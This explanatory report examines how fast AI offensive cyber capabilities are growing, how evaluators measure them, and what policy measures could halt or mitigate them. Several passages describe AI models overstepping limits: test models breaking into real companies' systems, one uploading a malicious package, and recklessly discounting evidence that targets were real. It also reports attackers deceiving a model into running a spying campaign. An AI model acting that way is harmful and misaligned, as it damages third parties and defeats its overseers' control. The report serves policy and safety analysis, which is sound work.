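# Can AI's offensive cyber capabilities be halted, or only mitigated?

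## What would it mean to halt or to mitigate an offensive cyber capability?

An AI model has an offensive cyber capability when it can find weaknesses in computer systems and use them to gain access or cause damage. Until 2025, hackers mostly used large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants) as helpers, to write more convincing scam emails or speed up work on malicious software. In September 2025, the AI developer Anthropic detected a spying campaign against roughly thirty organisations in which its own coding agent did most of the work. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts the agent's share of the tactical work at 80 to 90 per cent. A year later, the developer OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

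Some people think the world should stop AI's offensive cyber capabilities from growing, or at least from spreading. Others think this is impossible and that societies can only reduce the harm. But "halt" and "mitigate" each cover several quite different measures, and to distinguish those measures, one needs to know roughly how an attack works and where someone could intervene.

### Some vocabulary

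A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an *exploit* is a working method of using it. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not yet know about. Once they know, they can publish a *patch*, which corrects the flaw only for people who install it. Many install it late. The *patch gap* is the delay between a fix becoming public and users having it.

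An AI model consists of *weights*, which are numbers set during training. The developer of a *closed-weight* model keeps the weights and sells access through its own service, so it can watch what customers do and cut them off. Anyone can download, run and change an *open-weight* model, and the developer cannot take it back. *Safeguards* are measures that keep a model from helping with harmful requests, such as training it to refuse or running a second program that blocks suspicious activity.

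A model also needs a *harness*, the software around it that supplies tools, memory and a working loop. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The group behind the 2025 spying campaign got the highest possible risk score, though dozens of medium-risk users each used about as many attack techniques. The group stood out because it had built a harness that let the model chain those techniques and act on the results.

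### The stages of an attack

An attacker starts outside the network and looks for a way in, such as a company's website or an employee who opens the wrong file. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI systems on copies of 15 real web applications containing 110 vulnerabilities. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exploited 16.1 per cent of them, and 33 per cent when given more concrete hints, so much of the difficulty lay in knowing where to look. Stronger models have come out since. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes an expert-led test in which Astra attacked a hardened browser, one with extra layers of protection. Astra built an exploit that took effect when the browser opened a single file, escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer itself.

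Attackers who break into a machine often start with only an ordinary user's rights, so they next try to gain more privileges, ideally full control. Astra found several vulnerabilities in a hardened operating system and combined them to go from an account with no special rights to one with full privileges. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the security-testing firm Irregular, is more reserved. It reports that the model consistently found and exploited high-impact vulnerabilities but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The two findings may well be compatible, since breaking one well-protected program is easier than defeating a target with every defence in place.

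The attacker moves from the first machine to others on the network, collecting passwords and mapping what is there. Testers measure this on a *cyber range*, a simulated network with a built-in chain of weaknesses. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built one called "The Last Ones", which simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. By July the best closed-weight models were finishing it in 6 or 7 of 10 attempts.

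At the last stage the attacker reaches the goal, such as stealing data, locking it up for ransom or stopping something from working. In the 2025 campaign the AI agent sorted the stolen data itself. AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", tests attacks on the computers that run industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts a month later.

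These ranges are easier than real networks. The model starts with access, no defenders are watching, there is no penalty for setting off an alarm, and the designers have made sure the range can be completed. AISI concluded from its April test only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, and could not say how well the model would do against well-defended ones.

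Actual attackers use AI more at some stages of an attack than at others. Among the banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, 69 per cent used the model to develop attack tools, 22.5 per cent used it for gaining privileges or for the final, damaging stage, and only 6.5 per cent used it to move through a network. Lack of ability does not explain the low use inside networks, since GPT-5.5 did better after entry (31.7 per cent of tasks) than at entry in tests by Liu and colleagues. Guru and colleagues' sample includes only the customers that one company caught up to March 2026, so it reflects attackers' habits at that time more than what is possible now.

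### Growth, spread and harm

Someone who wants to stop "AI hacking" could be trying to stop any of three things.

One thing that could be halted is the growth of the capability, which happens mainly in training. Stopping training would freeze the weights of the best models, but existing models would probably still become somewhat more dangerous. AISI found that Mythos Preview got further on the cyber range the more text it could process per attempt, and the gains had not levelled off at the limit of 100 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Better harnesses would also make existing models more capable.

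Another is the spread of the capability to more people. A developer can sell access to a model or publish its weights. Thieves can copy the weights, and a rival can train its own model on the stronger model's outputs, a method called *distillation*. How far the spread can still be halted depends on the level of capability. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can now run on their own machines, as TechInformed reported. UK AISI tested it jointly with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts. Nobody can now halt the spread of capability at that level. But the institutes also tested whether models could turn a known browser vulnerability into an exploit, in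 41 tasks. The strongest closed-weight models achieved the most severe outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, in 20 of the 41 on average, and Kimi K3 achieved it in none. In July, at least, that higher level was not yet available in an open-weight model, so halting its spread could still have kept it from more people.

The third is harm, meaning successful attacks. It depends on the state of the target as much as on the model, and defenders can reduce it even if growth and spread continue unchecked.

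People usually use "halt" to mean stopping a capability's growth or spread, and "mitigate" to mean reducing its harm. Restricting access does some of both. It stops the capability from spreading to people without access for as long as the restriction lasts, but its main use is to give defenders time to make repairs, which is mitigation. *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a report from the US National Academies, which advise the US government on science, treats it this way, listing controlled access and limits on distribution among the measures that "may help mitigate risk and buy time". A claim that AI hacking can or cannot be halted therefore means little unless it specifies what would stop, who would stop it and for how long.

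### A ladder of measures

The measures under discussion run from stopping the technology at its source to cleaning up after an attack.

| Measure | Who must act | What it would prevent | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide stop on training | Every government with enough computing power on its territory | New models stronger than today's | Existing models, with better harnesses |
| Stop by the leading companies | A handful of developers, by choice or under law | The next advance at the frontier | Developers outside the agreement, who could catch up |
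| Ban on open release | Governments of the countries where open-weight developers work | Irreversible spread of new models | Models already downloaded, and theft |
| Export licences | The government of the country that produces the model | Use by foreigners without a licence | Attackers at home, and foreign models |
| Staged access | The developer | Use by people it has not vetted, for some months | Rival models that reach the same level |
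| Safeguards on public models | The developer | Much casual misuse | Users who get around them, and open-weight models |
| Patching | Software maintainers, then everyone who runs the software | Attacks through flaws that someone has found and fixed | Zero-days, and machines nobody updates |
| Detection and recovery | The organisation under attack | Lasting damage | The break-in itself |

A worldwide stop would require the most from governments, though fewer governments matter than "worldwide" suggests. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run the most advanced models. Those two countries would have to agree, and each would need some way to check on the other.

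There is a small precedent for companies halting development. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards in a test environment that it believed to be isolated, had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks while it tightened security. In August it also suspended internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, as it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It held back certain larger training runs for longer, restarted the main one on 28 August and released Astra on 3 September. This shows that a company can stop, but only one developer did so, partially and for a few weeks, and its aim was to make further development safe rather than to keep the capability from existing.

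Companies have also written down in advance what should make them act. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, finds that most members' policies include two triggers, which are a model giving people with little expertise serious help with sophisticated attacks and a model being able to carry out a whole attack alone. OpenAI's highest level, "Critical", requires that a model can develop working zero-day exploits in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at this level. OpenAI responded by delaying its release and strengthening safeguards, and then released it.

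A ban on open release would address the one form of spread that nobody can undo. Users can also remove safeguards more easily from open-weight models, according to ComplexDiscovery's account of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the UK and US tests, so removing them would change little. But Chinese companies now lead in open-weight models, so a US or EU ban would not cover the most capable ones. Export licences have a similar limit. In June 2026, the United States required Anthropic to obtain licences before any foreign person could use its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone.

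Developers have favoured staged access. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations that secure critical software, through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* gives the aim as "a window of time to find and fix vulnerabilities" before similar models reach the public or malicious actors. This period is the *preparation window*. Anthropic later sold one underlying model in two forms: Fable 5, with full safeguards, for the public, and Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for vetted defenders. The effect of withholding a model depends on the attacker. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, sorts attackers into groups, from thrill seekers who depend on publicly available tools to states with large teams and secret capabilities. Withholding a model hinders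 the thrill seekers considerably, but it has much less effect on a state that can build or steal an equivalent.

Limits on release and access also don't prevent harm that a model causes before release. OpenAI thought the models that broke into Hugging Face were still under the control of the people testing them. Only stopping the work itself or improving containment would prevent this kind of harm.

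On the lowest rungs, a very large number of people must act. A maintainer writes a patch once, but every organisation that runs the software has to install it. AI can speed up the maintainer's work. The UK Government, for example, ran weekly sessions in which its teams used frontier models to scan public government code for unknown flaws and deal with them. Installing fixes, checking alarms and coordinating a response across departments are harder to speed up, and the National Academies expect AI to favour attackers in the near term for this reason. Much of the work also falls to parties other than the target. As Lohn points out, an organisation may buy virus protection from one company and protection against floods of traffic from another, and disaster recovery firms are also part of the defence.

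### Four positions

The first position is that developers or governments should halt, or at least slow, the growth of AI's offensive cyber capabilities. Its supporters argue that defenders cannot repair the world's software as fast as models improve, and that a capability nobody has built cannot leak. They disagree about whether it would help for one country or a few companies to start alone.

The second is that a halt is futile, so effort should go into mitigation. Its main premise comes from the National Academies, which expect controls on access, hardware exports and distribution to slow the spread of the strongest capabilities only temporarily, and conclude that long-term security will depend more on resilience.

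People who take the third position accept that mitigation is necessary but worry that relying on it leads to complacency. Each new safeguard or patching programme can make the next, stronger model seem acceptable, and a government that believes it is coping has less reason to prepare for when it no longer can.

The fourth is that the danger is overstated. Woodward and Rogoyski partly agree. They point out that the campaigns observed so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords, and that AI companies that need enormous investment have a commercial reason to advertise how dangerous their products are. But they also expect the exposure to grow as models improve.

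## How fast is AI getting better at hacking?

Several research groups have tried to measure how fast AI's offensive cyber capabilities are growing by the length of the tasks a model can complete on its own. The length that the best models can manage has doubled roughly every five months since 2024. In the spring of 2026, the newest models began to complete even the longest tasks in the British government's collection. Evaluators then turned to harder tests, which show whether a model succeeds but do not provide a growth rate.

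### Measuring a time horizon

A model's *time horizon* is the length of the tasks it completes with a stated probability, measured by how long those tasks take human experts. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, developed this measure for software engineering, and other groups applied it to hacking.

AISI has a "narrow cyber suite" of self-contained tasks in which the model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system, for example by attacking a website or working out what a program does without its source code. The evaluators match each task with the time a human expert needs to complete it. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the others. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours.

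Next, the model attempts the tasks under fixed limits. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task, which covers everything the model reads and writes. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, so the evaluators fit a falling curve to the results. A common choice is the logistic curve:

p(L) = 1 / (1 + (L / h50)^β)

Here p(L) is the probability that the model completes a task that takes an expert time L, h50 is the 50 per cent horizon (the value of L at which p is one half), and β is how steeply success falls as L increases. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for L gives the 80 per cent horizon, h50 / 4^(1/β). If β is 1, the 80 per cent horizon is a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon, so one group's 50 per cent figure and another's 80 per cent figure are not directly comparable.

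AISI gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025 and which had an 80 per cent horizon of 16 minutes. This means AISI expects it to succeed four times in five at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble those in the suite and the model gets 2.5 million tokens. The model might take two minutes or two hours. The human time is only a rough measure of difficulty, since models fail at some tasks that people do quickly and easily do others that people find hard.

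### From horizons to a doubling time

To measure growth, the evaluators plot the horizon of each leading model against its release date and fit an exponential curve:

h(t) = h0 · 2^(t/d)

If the horizon starts at h0 and doubles every d months, it reaches h0 × 2^(t/d) after t months. A doubling time of 8 months means 2.8-fold growth in one year and 8-fold growth in two. A doubling time of 4.7 months means 5.9-fold growth in one year and 34-fold growth in two.

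Faster growth makes mitigation harder for defenders. An organisation might need 18 months to replace an old network, and in that time the horizon of the best models would grow 4.8-fold at the slower rate and 14-fold at the faster one. Faster growth also makes each month of a halt more valuable, if anyone can bring one about. If every developer stopped for six months and then resumed from the same point, the halt would delay a 1.7-fold increase at the slower rate and a 2.4-fold increase at the faster one.

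### What the studies found

In November 2025 AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months at both the 50 and 80 per cent levels. By February 2026 it had lowered its estimate of the doubling time for the 80 per cent horizon to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering). The estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out each model in turn to check how much the figure depended on any one of them. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software engineering, a broader but related skill.

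Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, ran a separate study with ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a doubling time of 9.8 months for models since 2019 and 5.7 months for models since 2024. With two million tokens per task, the study's two best models, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, had 50 per cent horizons of just over three hours. Clark notes in the newsletter *Import AI 452* that both models are above even the steeper trend line.

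An earlier, smaller study by Sean Peters, published in June 2025, estimated that the doubling time was about five months. The best models then had a 50 per cent horizon of six minutes. Peters acknowledges that each model had only one try at each task, that the human times relied heavily on AI assistance, and that all of the longer tasks came from capture-the-flag competitions, in which players hunt for text hidden behind a security flaw.

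| Estimate | Period | Success rate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters | up to June 2025 | 50% | about 5 months | 5.3-fold |
| AISI, first estimate | up to November 2025 | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| AISI, second estimate | late 2024 to February 2026 | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| Lyptus, long period | since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months | 2.3-fold |
| Lyptus, short period | since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
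| METR's software tasks | since late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |

Studies differ far more in their horizons than in their growth rates. Peters's horizon was six minutes in June 2025, and Lyptus's was three hours for models released in February 2026. That is a 30-fold rise in eight months, much faster than either study's own trend. Some of that rise is real progress, but a good part must come from differences in tasks and test conditions. Horizons are therefore meaningful only when compared with others from the same study.

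The estimated doubling times since 2024 agree more closely. All but AISI's first estimate fall between four and six months. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because every group used METR's method and tested many of the same models. Any flaw in the method would probably affect all the estimates.

Lyptus's two figures also show that growth has sped up. The doubling time is much shorter in recent years, whereas in a true exponential it would stay constant. The early figures may be unreliable, though, because a language model from 2019 could do almost no hacking, and a horizon of a few seconds is hard to measure.

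### The models outgrow the tests

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came soon after AISI's February estimate, and both performed well above the 8-month and 4.7-month trends. AISI's suite has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six in every attempt within the token limit. GPT-5.5 completed five of them in every attempt, and also the sixth once AISI lifted the limit.

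On the old trend, models would have reached eight hours in about August 2027. Getting there from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes takes about 4.9 doublings, or 23 months at 4.7 months each. Mythos Preview came out seven months after Sonnet 4.5, which at face value would mean a doubling every month and a half. AISI doesn't draw that conclusion, and six tasks couldn't support it. It says it is unclear whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

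Estimating a model's time horizon requires some failures, because they show the task length at which success begins to fall off. If a model completes every task, a horizon of 20 hours fits the data about as well as one of 200. AISI found that without the token limit, the models' success rates were so high that it could not calculate horizons at all.

Other tests have become less informative in the same way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning vulnerabilities into exploits. The score fell to 39.0 per cent on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, according to a blog post by the technology company noze, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*. On a harder test, ExploitGym, Astra scored 42.4 per cent. The older vulnerabilities may have been easier, or the model may have seen them in its training data. Either way,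 a perfect score on the old version is weak evidence of how the model would do on flaws that became known last month, which matter most during the patch gap.

### Attacks on whole networks

Time horizons are measured on separate exercises, but a real attack requires a model to link many steps and recover when one fails. AISI's cyber ranges test this ability. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI scored "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a corporate network. Each step counts as a milestone, so a model that gets stuck still earns partial credit. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the limit in the horizon tests.

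Mythos Preview reached the end in 3 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 then became the second model to do so. *GPT-5.5 Ties Claude Mythos in Enterprise Cyber Attack Tests, AISI Finds*, published by gentic news, reported that GPT-5.5 finished 2 of 10 attempts, but AISI's later figures list 3 of 10. The newer version of Mythos Preview, which was the first to complete "Cooling Tower", then finished 6 of 10. AISI takes this improvement as a warning that capability can jump between versions of the same model, without a new release that outsiders would notice.

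However, ten attempts is a small sample. A model with a true success rate of 45 per cent would succeed 3 times or fewer about a quarter of the time, and 6 times or more about as often. The rise from 3 to 6 on "The Last Ones" could therefore be luck, and the first success on "Cooling Tower" is better evidence of improvement.

Even a success rate of 3 in 10 is useful to an attacker who can try again. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 0.3 and ten attempts, that is 97 per cent. An 80 per cent horizon is a sensible standard for an assistant that people rely on, but a criminal with hundreds of possible targets can manage with a much lower success rate. The formula assumes that a failed attempt doesn't affect later ones, but on a real network it may set off an alarm and make the next attempt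 harder.

Because AI models had beaten "The Last Ones", AISI built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review it. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes it as a simulation of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The corporate, management and research parts of the network each have their own system for controlling who can log in. Administrators work from a dedicated machine, and protective software runs on the computers. The model starts on a machine connected to the network but has no password for anything there, and it has to gain administrator control of the research part.

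Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no planted route, so its designers did not know in advance whether anyone could get through it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced the results on 1 December. The test covered three OpenAI models: GPT-5.6 Sol from July, GPT-6 Astra from September, and a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November.

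| Model | Attempts solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, the figure most headlines used, and cost about $50. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, who had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". Some reports compared the five hours with the five months it took to build the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) objects that this compares building a test with passing it, and doesn't show how long a human attacker would need.

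GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. A model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would do that only about one time in twenty, so Astra's true rate on this range is very probably higher. Sol's failure is less conclusive, since AISI says it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. Still, OpenAI's models went from no successes to succeeding on every attempt in two months, and the next version cut the median cost by about 60 per cent within another two months.

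To break in, the two Astra models formed hypotheses about the systems, designed experiments to test these hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI paid particular attention to this behaviour, which it had not seen in its ranges before. The behaviour matters for defenders because much security software works by recognising known techniques, and a model that devises new ones is harder to catch that way.

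### Attacks on real software and devices

Zero Energy is a simulation, whereas FrontierCyber, Irregular's suite of 226 challenges, uses current software and hardware that anyone can buy or download. Each challenge has a goal that Irregular can verify, and none contains a deliberately planted flaw. Some can be solved with a known vulnerability, while others require the model to discover a new one.

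GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of the challenges (15 per cent) and GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38 per cent). Astra found and exploited several zero-days that Sol had missed. One affected a widely used database system, including its latest release, and would let an attacker who could reach the server over a network run commands on it. Another was in the part of a common browser that runs the code in web pages. Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox for that challenge, so an attacker would need a second flaw to take over an ordinary computer. A third let an app on an up-to-date phone change or delete text messages that it had permission only to read.

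| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Neither model solved any Elite challenges, and most of the Medium and Hard ones also remained unsolved. This is the clearest evidence that the strongest models of 2026 still had limits, at least in September. Irregular's results do not cover GPT-6.2 Astra.

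In the table, Sol did no worse on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. So below the Elite level, the experts' predictions of difficulty were a poor guide to how well the models did. This is a problem for time horizons, which assume that tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. The problem may be smaller for time horizons because a measured time is more precise than a predicted grade, but AISI also relies on experts' estimates for most of its tasks.

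Irregular ran two other test suites. On ten long scenarios, each covering an attack from planning to completion, the average success rate rose from 27 per cent for Sol to 59 per cent for Astra, and Astra completed nine of the ten at least once. On a set of shorter exercises, Astra succeeded every time at simulated network attacks and at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but it barely improved on Sol at evading detection, scoring 52 per cent to Sol's 51.

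### Why the tests may understate ability

The token limit is probably the largest source of understatement. McFadyen and colleagues looked at ten models' results on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and five models' results on "The Last Ones". They conclude from these results, and from tests in other fields, that newer models gain more from a large token budget than older ones, because the newer models can use it to solve harder tasks. A fixed limit therefore hides more of a new model's ability than of an old one's. This lowers the measured horizons and probably also makes measured growth slower than actual growth.

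*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of Lyptus's study, reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon rose 3.4-fold, from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, when the testers raised the token limit from 2 million to 10 million. At Lyptus's recent doubling time, new models would take about ten months to produce the same gain.

AISI keeps its limit so that models from different years can be compared. Results at low budgets also show what an attacker with little money could do, while results at high budgets show what a state or a rich criminal group could do. But the cost of a large budget now excludes few people. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73 million tokens, about 29 times the limit in AISI's horizon tests, and cost $168.

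Most of these tests also use a simple harness and leave the model to work alone. A skilled attacker would build better tools around the model and step in when it got stuck. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker. It considers the Zero Energy result a lower bound, and expects better harnesses, larger budgets or human guidance to improve on the results.

### Why the tests may overstate it

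AISI switched off the models' safeguards for Zero Energy, so the result shows what the models can do without them. This is relevant to what people could do if they got around the safeguards, had permission to use a version with fewer of them, or stole the weights. It does not show what an ordinary customer could do with the public version.

The lack of defenders is a more serious gap. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers but nobody, human or AI, to investigate an alarm and shut the intruder out. The median run took 15 hours, which would give an alert security team plenty of time to respond. Evasion is also the one skill in which Irregular found no improvement. But many organisations have no security team on watch at night or at weekends, and the median run was almost three times as fast as with the previous model. AISI has said it will add active defences to its ranges. Until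 it does, success rates on them are best read as applying to unattended networks.

An error in the simulated router also let the models reach protected internal services directly, without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. They still had no passwords, but AISI says they in effect began with a foothold inside the network. Zero Energy therefore tested what a model can do after entry and provides little evidence about entry, where GPT-5.5 was weaker in the tests by Liu and colleagues. The zero-days Astra found for Irregular suggest that newer models are better at entry too, but no test has yet shown a model getting through a network like Zero Energy from the outside. AISI plans to run the next version from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside.

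Two technical shortcuts also made the range easier to attack. AISI turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords and similar secrets, because it did not work well inside the simulation. AISI also tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November on computers that lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A well-run company would have installed those updates, but many companies would not have.

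### Flaws that could cut either way

Some weaknesses make the estimates less certain without clearly making them too high or too low. The human times could be too long or too short, particularly for the six longest tasks, for which AISI timed only a few people. With so few long tasks, one that happens to suit AI models can shift the estimate. The trends are also based on few models.

Zero Energy is also small. It has no cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten old machines that real companies accumulate, which would give an attacker more ways in but also more to search. A real company is likely to be messier and less carefully secured. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI五小时攻破最难"黑客考题"*, reports that Peter Haigh, a deputy chief technology officer at the NCSC, thinks the latest models could quite possibly break into some British organisations' networks, given the level of security the NCSC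 usually sees.

The horizon studies probably understate ability, because their low token limit affects every result, especially those of the newest models. It is harder to say whether Zero Energy does, because the models could use more tokens there but were also helped by the foothold and the lack of defenders. Its results are strong evidence that a model can take over a reasonably well-secured network that nobody is watching, but much weaker evidence about a network with a competent security team.

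### Growth since the summer of 2026

All of the doubling times above are based on models from before April 2026, and the later results can't be used to calculate a new one. That would require tasks measured on a common scale of difficulty, and AISI cannot say how many times harder Zero Energy is than "The Last Ones". AISI has also tested only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy so far. Irregular's count of solved challenges rose 2.5-fold between two models released two months apart, but that count depends on how many challenges the designers included at each difficulty level, so it can't be converted into a time horizon.

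AISI raised its forecasts several times during 2026 and, as Thesis9 reports, sees no evidence that the acceleration is slowing. The models released after its February estimate have beaten the trend, and Zero Energy was solved the first time anyone used it. So 4.7 months now looks more like a cautious figure for growth in 2026 than an exaggerated one. Still, 2026 may have been an unusual jump, and growth may return to the older rate. AISI warns that its curve is neither a prediction nor a law, and progress could plateau before models solve the still unsolved Elite challenges. But a government that plans its defences around the 8-month estimate of November 2025 would be assuming slower progress than models have already shown.

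## How much of this capability shows up in real attacks?

AI-assisted attacks became much more common in the autumn of 2026. British officials say the ones they have seen exploited long-known weaknesses. In most publicly described cases, the damage was no worse than human hackers had caused before. The largest theft of the period, from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, is an exception in size, but it is very hard to say how much AI contributed to it.

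### Attacks by people using AI

Outsiders still know more about who did what in the 2025 spying campaign than in any other case. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. People picked the targets, built the harness and deceived Claude, Anthropic's model, into treating the work as legitimate security testing. Guru and colleagues report that Claude then looked for ways in, broke into a public-facing server, collected login keys and used them to move through the victim's cloud systems. It also gathered and compressed tens of thousands of internal records, and a person directed the final download.

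The group broke into government and critical infrastructure systems in several countries, but succeeded against only a few of its roughly thirty targets. Maschmeyer (2026), in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, notes that Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret. He concludes that the same method would probably have failed against one particular high-value target. That seems right for 2025 models, though a spy agency interested in thirty organisations may be satisfied with access to a few.

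In February 2026, a small, unidentified group of activists used Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT to steal 150 gigabytes of data from the Mexican government. The activists directed the models throughout, using more than 1,000 prompts. Maschmeyer points out that a month earlier another group, Chronus, had taken more than 15 times as much data from the same government with human hackers. But this comparison leaves out how many skilled people and how many hours each theft took, which is where AI would make the most difference.

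By the autumn, attackers could use ARTEX instead of building their own harness. ARTEX is an open-source AI tool for penetration testing, in which security staff attack their own organisation's systems to find weak points. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that attackers were abusing it within weeks of its July release. It disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October, but copies kept spreading. A count of ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November found 8,427, of which 7,596 first appeared after the takedown. Some of the panels belong to researchers and legitimate testers.

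Attackers also needed to give less guidance. At a conference, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). The attacker named the target and asked the model to find a way in, without telling it what to examine or how. Within ninety minutes, it had found and exploited a flaw. The public account covers the break-in but not what the attacker took.

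The European Commission detected an attack on 22 October and confirmed it four weeks later. It was the first attack using an AI tool that the EU had reported (Deccan Chronicle, *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms*, 2026). The tool was reportedly ARTEX, and the attack disrupted payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation services for more than ten days (Martin, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*, 2026). The Commission had taken several services offline as a precaution, which may account for some of the disruption. It notified affected individuals, but investigators found no evidence of a breach affecting staff broadly and knew of no ransom demand. The attacker is unknown (Cameron, *European Union hit by 'AI-generated' cyber attack*, 2026), and the Commission's spokesman did not explain what the AI did and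 what people did.

### Break-ins by models under test

In several other cases, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026, nobody meant to attack anyone. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents of Anthropic's own, which the company disclosed between 30 July and 9 September. Anthropic's testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN and The Indian Express reported in August and September.

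*With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam, 2026) attributes the break-ins to faulty test environments rather than to models outsmarting their developers, who could have avoided the faults by following cybersecurity standards that are years old. Anthropic acknowledges the configuration error but also judged its models' behaviour to be misaligned, because they discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. The two explanations are compatible, since either proper isolation or a more cautious model would have prevented the break-ins.

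These incidents are the most direct evidence that the ability measured in tests carries over to real companies, whose systems nobody designed to be solvable. They can't be used to calculate a success rate, though, because failed attempts are much less likely to become known.

### What attackers use AI for

To see what attackers usually do with AI, Guru and colleagues matched the activity of the 832 banned accounts in their study to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods. The catalogue sorts *techniques*, such as disguising a malicious file, under 14 *tactics*, such as avoiding detection. Together, the accounts used Claude for all 14 tactics. The median account used it for 16 techniques, and 84.4 per cent used it to avoid detection.

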